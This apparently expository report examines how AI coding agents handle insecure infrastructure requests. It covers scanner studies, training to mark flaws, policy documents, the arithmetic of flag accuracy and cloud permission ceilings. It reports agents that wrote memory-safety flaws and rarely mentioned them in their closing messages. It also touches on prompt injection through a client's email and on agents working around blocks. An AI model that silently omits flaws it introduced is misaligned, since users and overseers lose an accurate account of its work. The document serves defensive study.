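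Claude was much better at checking GLITCH's reports than at finding flaws itself. On the Puppet scripts, GLITCH found 94% of the flaws, but only 42% of its reports were correct. When Claude judged which reports were false alarms, its F1 was 89%. Mei and Fu used Claude's judgements to train a model over 500 times smaller to do the same, and GLITCH combined with this filter reached 83%. An agent might therefore do best to run a scanner first and then judge each finding in context.

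### When the request invites a flaw

In these tests, the models were asked to look for flaws. Firouzi and colleagues also tested requests for code that lead towards an insecure result, basing them on 89 insecure patterns from the GitHub files. One request might ask for passwords protected with SHA1, an outdated method, without mentioning that it is insecure. They then repeated the test with the word "secure" added to the requests.

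| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini | ChatGPT, asked for "secure" code | Gemini, asked for "secure" code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no warning | 75% | 56% | 44% | 34% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | 37% | about 39% | about 58% |
| Secure | 7% | 7% | 17% | 8% |

The two figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the other results. They suggest that the word "secure" made the models warn far more often but rarely changed the code enough to make it secure. Warning without securing the code isn't necessarily a failure. If a user specifically asks for SHA1, supplying it and explaining the problem follows the instruction and informs the user. But the warning doesn't protect a system if the user copies only the code.

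The paper also describes a user in a hurry who asked ChatGPT for a plainly insecure script, with a fixed administrator password and a service that anyone could reach from anywhere. ChatGPT wrote the script without a warning, and gave none when the user asked it to explain the code. When asked directly about security, it listed most of the problems but missed the default administrator account.

Both models are now well out of date, and neither was working as an agent, but this is still the closest published test of how models respond to insecure instructions for infrastructure. No experiment appears to have measured how often an agent with access to a cloud account objects when a user asks for a public bucket, an open port or an over-broad role. Shaw's test included insecure requests but accepted only code as an answer.

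### Warnings without being asked

Evidence on unprompted warnings comes mainly from ordinary programming. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on 300 questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. Each question contained vulnerable code, but the person asking wanted help with something else. In one, a programmer wanted to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses. The program also switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept the connection. All three models solved the stated problem without mentioning the disabled check.

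For half of the questions, people on the site had pointed out the vulnerability in a reply. GPT-4 warned about 40% of these, Llama 3 about 28% and Claude 3 about 22%. For the other half, nobody on the site had mentioned a vulnerability, and the researchers rewrote the code so that the models would be less likely to recognise it from training. The rates fell to 12–17%, so the models may have been partly repeating warnings they had seen. When they did warn, they usually explained the cause and the fix in more detail than the people on the site.

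*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by removing a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asking the agents to write it again. The missing piece was at the site of a known memory-safety flaw, an error that can let an attacker crash or take over a program. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure.

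When an agent reproduced the flaw, the researchers made two copies of the conversation and continued each one. In one, they asked whether the new code contained any bugs, and in the other, they asked why the agent had written it that way. They also checked whether the agent had warned about the flaw in its original closing message.

| Agent's model | Named the flaw when asked to review | Warned about it in the closing message |
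|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 warned in 5.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, even 11.8% is at most about a dozen warnings, so the ranking of the models means little. The difference between the two columns is far too large to be chance. In the review, agents got credit only for identifying the specific flaw, not for vague remarks about security.

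These were memory errors, not cloud settings. An open firewall rule is easier to see than a missing length check in C, so an agent might mention it more often. But an agent could copy insecure infrastructure code in the same way. If a company's Terraform files already contain several rules that admit `0.0.0.0/0`, an agent adding another server might copy them.

### Why a model can name a flaw and still write it

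Other studies have also found that models can recognise vulnerabilities in code they wrote themselves. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 AI-written programs that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and returned each to the model that wrote it. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so it did not measure false alarms, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports the same ability and suggests that models prioritise working code over security when they write. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls the difference between recognising vulnerabilities and avoiding them the "knowledge–actuation gap".

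The experiments don't show whether the agents knew about the flaws and kept quiet. An agent may notice a flaw only when a question about bugs makes it re-examine the code for that purpose, in which case it had nothing to report when it finished the task. Or it may have noticed the problem but put consistency with the project first. In 75% to 79% of their explanations, Sun and colleagues' agents said they had followed similar code elsewhere, but such explanations are weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's account of its deletion. The controlled comparison is better evidence of copying, but it doesn't show whether the agent noticed that the code it copied was insecure.

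A separate review step before agents finish, which Sun and colleagues suggest, should help if agents don't look for flaws. If they notice flaws but leave them out of the closing message, developers would need to change what agents report. Studying the agents' reasoning while they write could help show which is happening.

Human developers show a similar gap between knowing about security and asking for it. In the coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), no participant put security requirements in the first prompt, although they could describe security concerns when asked. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), only seven participants mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. In one exchange in that study, GitHub's Copilot was told to act as a security expert but wrote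 code with all three of the mistakes the researchers were looking for, including accepting any website's certificate as genuine. It improved the code when asked to review it.

Newer models may write fewer flaws. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) examined 16 pieces of software by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A search for four insecure constructions, including public access to storage, found none. It raised ten false alarms, several of them over code that guarded against the problem. A search for a longer list of constructions did find some, including a debugging mode that could let a stranger run commands on an internet-facing server. Sixteen samples are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason not to assume that the Terraform results for older models apply to newer ones.

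### Training a model to mark flaws

Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GENSIAC*, trained models to point out flaws in infrastructure code while writing it as well as when reviewing it. They started with 196,000 Ansible, Chef and Puppet scripts from public repositories and used GLITCH to find nine types of flaw. From the flawed scripts they kept 11,000 and added a comment above each line that GLITCH had reported. This is a shortened example from the trained model's output, for a service that stores data in memory:

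```
# Security smell! Unrestricted IP address
memcached_listen_ip: "0.0.0.0"
```

GPT-4 then wrote a request for each script, brief for half of them and step by step for the rest. This produced 11,000 writing examples, in which the model receives the request and should produce the script with its comments. The same scripts also provided 11,000 review examples, in which the model receives the script without the comments and should add them.

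The researchers used the examples to fine-tune CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the 13-billion-parameter version on 148 scripts that people had checked, with 229 flaws to mark. The model had to mark them first while writing the scripts from requests and then while reviewing them.

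| Model | F1 when writing | F1 when reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama before training | 28% | 30% |
| Trained on writing examples only | 67% | 14% |
| Trained on review examples only | 24% | 85% |
| Trained on both | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4, without this training | 55% | 59% |

The two middle rows are the most informative. Training CodeLlama on reviews made it an excellent reviewer but did not improve its warnings while writing code, and training it on writing made it a worse reviewer. The two skills were separate, at least in this small model, so a developer who trains a model to find vulnerabilities can't assume it will mention them as it works.

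The training didn't reduce the model's ability to write working code. Its average score for valid syntax rose from 93% to 100%, and its score for doing what the request asked rose from 79% to 93%. GPT-4 assigned the second score by reading the code, so that score is less reliable than a test that runs the code.

The model learned to mark flaws with comments rather than fix them, so the service in the example would still accept connections from anywhere. Li and colleagues chose this approach partly because many flaws can't be fixed without more information from the user, such as which addresses need access. A comment is useful if somebody reads the file before applying it, but an agent that applies the file itself could leave the port open without anyone seeing the warning.

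The gains carried over only partly to languages left out of training. When the researchers trained CodeLlama on two of the three languages and tested it on the third, it reached an F1 of 71% reviewing Puppet scripts, compared with 81% after training on all three. For Ansible, the score barely moved, from 39% to 40%. The researchers didn't test Terraform or any type of flaw outside the nine, so there is no evidence that the model would flag an unfamiliar kind of exposure. On services open to any address, which were in the training data, CodeLlama scored 55% when writing scripts, below GPT-4's 74%.

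The overall scores may overstate everyday performance for two reasons. Every training and test script contained a flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would add warnings to a sound file. The test prompt also asked the model to report any weaknesses, because untrained models rarely mentioned them when asked only to write a script, so the scores don't directly measure how often the trained model would warn a user who asked only for working code. The training labels were probably noisy too, since GLITCH raises so many false alarms. Of the 270 flagged scripts the researchers first drew for their test, 148 remained after they checked them by hand.

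Other projects train models to write more secure code or to detect flaws, without focusing on warnings. Chauhan summarises two of them. TerraFormer trains a model on examples of Terraform, then with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the output and sets the reward. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model can outperform models 50 times its size on correctness and compliance with security policies. GenKubeSec trains a model to detect 169 types of misconfiguration in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 99% of its reports were correct. Both results suggest that a small model can learn a defined set of rules well. But *SoK* examines cases involving a model trained for secure coding and concludes that such training only changes where failures occur, without closing the gap between what models know and what they do.

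## Whether agents should flag insecure requests from their own users

A developer who trains a model to recognise security flaws still has to decide what it should do when its own user asks for one. The user may be making a mistake or may have a good reason, and the agent often can't tell which. For example, a user might ask an agent to "make this bucket public so the client can download the file", when the bucket, `example-reports`, holds a report for each month and the client has a right to see only November's.

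### Five possible responses

The agent could comply without mentioning the risk. It would turn off Block Public Access, add the public policy and reply with the address of `2026-11.pdf`. The client would get the file, and could also get October's by changing the month in the address.

The agent could make the same change, then tell the user that anyone can now download every report and give the command that reverses this. The reports then stay exposed until the user reads the message and acts on it. How much the delay matters depends on what the agent has opened. Based on the average times from the decoy experiments, the chance that a stranger gets in within an hour is about 0.05% for a public bucket and 28% for a remote login with a weak password. If the agent works overnight and the user reads the message 12 hours later, the chances are 0.6% and 98%. A warning after the change may be good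 enough for many buckets, but it comes too late for a badly protected server. It may also come too late for this bucket, because the client already knows where to look.

The agent could instead offer a safer route to the same goal. AWS can create a link that lets whoever holds it download one file for a limited time:

```
aws s3 presign s3://example-reports/2026-11.pdf --expires-in 86400
```

The link works for a day (86,400 seconds) and the bucket stays private, but anyone the client forwards the link to can use it. If the agent works under temporary credentials, the link stops working when they expire, possibly before the client clicks on it. The link also wouldn't work for a client whose software fetches a report from a fixed address every month. But it gives this client access to only the file. The agent can suggest it only because the user mentioned the purpose. If the user had just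 written "make this bucket public", the agent would have had to guess or ask.

The agent could also list what would become public and ask for confirmation, or it could refuse. Refusal protects the reports only if the user gives up, because a user with access to the AWS console can open the bucket by hand within minutes, without having heard of the expiring link.

| Response | If the user has overlooked the other reports | If the user wants everything public |
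|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Exposed until somebody notices | No delay |
| Comply and say so | Exposed until the user reads the message and acts | One more sentence to read |
| Offer an expiring link | Not exposed | The user has to repeat the request |
| Ask for confirmation | Exposed only if the user approves anyway | The work waits for an answer |
| Refuse | Exposed only if the user does it by hand | The user has to do it by hand |

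The expiring link is the best response to this request, but it doesn't suit every public bucket. If the bucket held only pictures for a website, the agent should make it public and say so in a sentence. If it held passports and the user still wanted it public, the agent should mention the passports and ask the user to confirm, which would be worth the delay. Refusal makes sense mainly when the employer has forbidden the change or the user appears to be stealing data.

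### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Silent compliance conflicts with OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The *Model Spec* asks models to report the side effects of their actions, especially those the request didn't clearly imply. It lists "expanding permissions to systems or data" as a side effect, alongside spending money and deleting files. It also asks models to tailor their actions narrowly to the objective, which favours the expiring link.

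Whether the agent should wait for an answer is less clear. OpenAI says a model should announce actions that are logically necessary for a request but can take them without approval, and should ask first about actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. The user literally asked for a public bucket, so the agent could announce the change and go ahead. But the client can download the file without October's report becoming public, so the agent could equally conclude that it should ask. OpenAI also tells models to lean towards asking before a potentially harmful action if the user may have made a mistake. The agent should probably ask here, since the user wrote "the file" and the change would expose every file in the bucket.

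The closest example in the Spec involves a company wiki that an attacker has altered. The user asks the assistant to follow the wiki's security instructions, which include disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator access. OpenAI prefers that the assistant question the instructions and ask for confirmation. But those instructions come from a web page, and the assistant would have more reason to follow them if the user had typed them personally. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead so that the user can recover them. Offering an expiring link follows the same pattern.

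Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), takes a similar position, using examples from programming. It says that a model fixing one bug should point out any others it notices, though not necessarily fix them. If the model disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. The document also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which counts against refusal.

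Askell and colleagues give users freedom over decisions "within their own life and purview". An engineer's purview includes naming a bucket, but arguably not deciding whether strangers can read another client's reports. Askell and colleagues also want the model to give weight to the interests of people who aren't its users. An agent therefore has more reason to object when the files are other people's passports than when they are the user's own drafts.

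Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models can fall short. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested, for example, rarely mentioned the flaws they had just introduced. The version of the Spec described above dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of the models' abilities, but it also made "a few other small changes", so the wording on side effects may now differ slightly.

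### Who should receive the flag

The user is the obvious person for an agent to warn because they can explain or withdraw the request within seconds. But the user may also be trying to get a file to a client before a deadline, and so may dismiss the warning.

The employer's security team doesn't share that deadline and knows the company's rules. But an agent shouldn't decide by itself to report its user. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality and gives whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI also ranks the business that configures an agent above the person who uses it, so the business can still tell the agent to send certain changes to the security team. It should tell staff about this arrangement. If they learn of it only when the security team calls, some will probably go back to changing settings by hand, with no agent to warn them.

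An agent can log an insecure request without interrupting anyone. OpenAI suggests that models document the actions they take and explain how to reverse them. An entry that identifies the agent, the request and the change would help an investigator who would otherwise see only the engineer's credentials, but it protects the reports only if somebody reads it in time.

A company could use all three, for example by logging every change, telling the user about each new public setting, and alerting the security team only when the exposed data belongs to outsiders. Agents must send the security team only a small share of the flags. If 100 engineers each received 28 flags a month and the team was copied on all of them, it would have 2,800 a month to read.

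### Reasons to flag and the objections to them

Many users don't know they are taking a risk. After Claude wrote a password into a file and reminded the user to change it, Trail of Bits doubted that many people would. The firm wanted AI companies to make insecure output harder to get by accident, though not impossible. The same doubt applies to flagging insecure requests, since a warning that leaves the user with extra work may achieve little. If the agent provides an expiring link instead, the user can send it immediately.

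One objection is that the user may have reasons the agent can't see. The reports might be test data, or the contract might entitle the client to all of them. This is a good argument against refusing the request but a weak one against flagging it, because the user can reply in a few words. The company can also record the reason once, for instance by labeling the bucket as intentionally public, so that the agent needn't raise the matter again. The objection is stronger when the agent works unattended at night, because nobody can answer its question and the client would have no file until morning. In that case, the agent could create the expiring link and leave the wider change for the user to approve.

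Insecure settings also affect the people whose data is stored. A user can accept a risk to their own work, but the travellers whose passports were in the open bucket described in *Stratosphere* had no say in its settings. Still, an agent that blocked every request involving other people's data would soon lose its users, because companies handle such data in most of their work and share much of it legitimately. By flagging the risk, the agent at least makes sure that whoever decides for those people knows about it.

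If an agent flags an insecure request before making the change, the user needs only a few seconds to read the warning. After an exposure, the company may have to search its access logs, replace keys and write to customers.

However, many owners want their buckets public. Companies use them for website pictures, software downloads and open datasets, and users would learn nothing new from a warning about each one. An agent can often recognise such a bucket from its label or file names. When it can't, it would have to open the files, which requires access to data that the task itself doesn't need. An agent may therefore need broader permissions to flag well. A separate program that labels sensitive data would avoid this problem, because the agent would only have to read the labels.

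The most serious objection is that people stop reading warnings when they get too many, and even a fairly accurate agent can produce too many.

### How many flags would be right

As with flawed files, most flags are false alarms when real problems are rare. If 10 of an agent's 200 changes expose something unintentionally, and it flags 90% of these and 10% of the rest, the user sees 28 flags, of which 9 (32%) are right. In general, let *b* be the share of changes that are unintended exposures, *h* the share of those that the agent flags, and *f* the share of the remaining changes that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

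*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *h* at 90% and *f* at 10%, flags are right more often than wrong only if *b* is above 10%. In this example *b* is 5%, so most flags are wrong.

The company can raise *b* without a better model by having the agent flag only changes that open sensitive data to the internet. Suppose 28 of the 200 changes do this, including 8 of the 10 unintended exposures.

| The agent checks | Changes checked | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Exposures missed |
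|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 200 | 9 | 19 | 32% | 1 |
| Internet-facing changes to sensitive data | 28 | 7.2 | 2 | 78% | 2.8 |

The user now sees about nine flags instead of 28, and most of them are right, but the agent misses nearly two more exposures. It would no longer flag an over-broad role or a change like the one at Meta, which opened data to colleagues but not to the internet.

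The narrow rule gives users 7.2 chances to stop an exposure, compared with 9 when the agent checks everything, so it can still prevent more harm if users are more than 25% more likely to act on its correct flags (9 ÷ 7.2 = 1.25). That seems likely because about three in four of its flags are right, compared with one in three when the agent checks everything. But this is a guess about how users behave, and an experiment with real users would be better evidence.

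The calculation also assumes that the agent is as accurate on the 28 changes as on all 200. It may be less accurate, because intended and unintended exposures of sensitive data can look alike. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the 20 intended changes instead of 10%, it would raise six false alarms and 55% of its flags would be right, still much better than 32%. The agent also has to know which data is sensitive. If it mistook a quarter of the sensitive files for harmless ones, its correct flags would fall from 7.2 to 5.4.

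### What a 93% approval rate means

Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's figure that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. They take this as a sign that people approve broad access to get on with their work. OpenAI similarly warns that too many confirmations could lead users to confirm everything automatically.

If users approve 93% of prompts regardless of content, flags prevent almost no exposures. Users would reject 7% of the 9 correctly flagged requests in the example, which would prevent 0.6 exposures on average.

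But careful users could produce the same figure. Suppose the agent asks for approval of all 200 changes. If users approve 93% of them, they reject 14, which is enough to stop all 10 unintended exposures. Most prompts deserve approval, so careful and careless users alike would have a high overall approval rate. The useful number would be the approval rate for prompts that users should reject. A company could measure that by occasionally inserting a harmless fake prompt with an obviously bad change, much as many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails.

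The content of a prompt probably also matters, because "Allow this action?" gives the user nothing to judge. OpenAI asks models to state what information they would send, who would receive it and whether anything about the request looks unusual. For the bucket, the agent might write "This lets anyone download all 11 monthly reports, not just November's", so the user can see at once whether that is what they meant.

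Parkinson and colleagues point out that approval decisions also rarely take account of what the agent can already do or how often it has asked. They propose giving each agent a budget that is partly used up by each temporary permission. When the budget runs out, the agent sends its owner one combined request instead of a string of prompts. This would interrupt the owner less often, but the owner might skim a long combined request, just as reviewers skim a long Terraform plan.

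The 93% figure and the false-alarm arithmetic are a reason to use confirmations sparingly. They are a weaker objection to adding a sentence to the agent's report or offering a safer route, because the user can continue without clicking through a prompt.

### Teaching an agent when to flag

Developers need examples of requests that deserve a flag, but experts may not agree on which ones do. Three practitioners rated a sample of tasks for *Compared to What?* and barely agreed on which ones posed a meaningful security decision. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.059 on that question and 0.391 on whether a task was realistic.

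Kappa compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means that two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.059 means that they agree 53% of the time. A model that had learned one rater's judgements perfectly would then agree with the other rater only slightly more often than chance.

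The result is more a reason for caution than a measure of how much experts disagree in general. The percentages Shaw published for the sample could come from as few as 18 tasks. Kappa can also be close to zero when raters agree nearly all the time. If two raters each answer "yes" for 95% of tasks, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.05. This could have happened here, because many of the simpler tasks deliberately pose a security decision. The practitioners also saw only a description of each task, and an expert who doesn't know what a public bucket contains can't judge how much its exposure matters.

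Developers could depend less on opinions by building test accounts in which they have decided beforehand who may read each file. The same request would appear twice, once for a bucket of website pictures and once for the monthly reports. The agent would earn a reward *r* for a flag in the second case, pay a penalty *k* for a flag in the first, and get nothing for staying silent. If it judges the probability of an unintended exposure to be *p*, flagging pays when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k*, which means

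*p* > *k* / (*r* + *k*)

If the penalty is a quarter the size of the reward, the agent should flag whenever *p* is above 20%. If there is no penalty, it does best by flagging everything. Sound examples therefore matter as much as flawed ones. Every training script in GENSIAC contained a flaw, so a model could not learn from them when not to flag.

Training a model to drop unnecessary caveats could easily remove some important security flags as well. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback. The update was for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT, so its effect on cloud agents is unknown.

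Askell and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. They believe that training a narrow rule into a model can change its wider character. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to warn about every public bucket could similarly produce an agent that attaches a disclaimer to everything. They generally prefer to teach judgement, but accept firm rules where mistakes are severe enough. On that view, a developer would explain to the model why exposures matter, train it on varied cases, and keep fixed rules for a few changes, such as opening a database of medical records to the internet.

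### Limits outside the model

A flag helps only if the agent notices the problem and the user heeds the warning. A company can avoid relying on either by having the cloud provider enforce some limits regardless of what the agent tries to do.

An administrator can turn on Block Public Access for an entire AWS account. The agent's attempt to make the bucket public then fails, unless its role also lets it remove the block. But this setting covers only storage, not open database ports or over-broad roles. It also doesn't stop the agent from giving one named outside account access to every report, because AWS doesn't treat that as public. Expiring links still work, which helps this user, but an agent could also use one to send a payroll file to the wrong person. A company with a public website usually needs an exception, such as a separate account for public files. An agent with access to both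 accounts could copy a private report into the public one.

The block needs protection from the agent itself, and a permission ceiling can provide it. A ceiling is a second policy that an administrator controls. The agent can do only what both its role and the ceiling allow. This statement in a ceiling prevents the agent from changing the block, even if its role permits every action:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
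  "Action": [
    "s3:PutAccountPublicAccessBlock",
    "s3:PutBucketPublicAccessBlock"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

It also stops the agent from turning the block back on where somebody has left it off, because AWS uses the same permissions to turn it on and off.

Ordinary ceilings don't prevent harm that comes from combining permissions that are each acceptable. An agent may need to read the reports for one task and send files to clients for another, and with both permissions it can send the wrong report. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose a ceiling on combinations, under which an agent could not have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change outside systems during one session. Suppose the agent has read an email from the client, which counts as untrusted input, and then the November report. The system would block it from opening the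 bucket or sending a link. The block would remain even if the agent had since given up its access to the email, because a hidden instruction in the email could still be influencing the agent.

That rule would stop an attacker from using the client's email to leak the reports. It would also block this user's legitimate request, so a person would have to send the file. Its designers say the rule cannot track data that the agent passes to an unrelated program or user.

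A scan before deployment can stop a Terraform change that contains a public policy, but not the same change made with a command. It also can't tell the website's pictures from the reports, so a rule either blocks both or allows both. A file that passes one scanner may well fail another. On the 1,196 generated files in *Compared to What?*, Checkov and KICS each reported about 14,000 findings, while Trivy reported about 10,750.

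Trail of Bits suggested that cloud providers reject the passwords and other poor patterns that chatbots commonly produce. This would protect beginners who do not know that scanners exist. A provider can easily recognise a well-known password, but it cannot know which of its customers' reports are confidential.

Limits and flags work well together. When the account-wide block stops a request, an agent trained to flag can explain why and offer the expiring link instead of looking for a way around the error. But tighter limits also mean that a smaller share of flags will be right. Suppose the limits stop 20 of the 200 changes, including 6 of the 10 unintended exposures, which leaves 4 among the remaining 180 changes. An agent that checked all 180 with the same accuracy as before would raise about 21 flags, and fewer than four would be right. As a company tightens its limits, it should therefore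 have the agent flag fewer kinds of change and focus on those that a fixed rule can't describe, such as a narrow, well-formed policy that gives one client access to another's reports.
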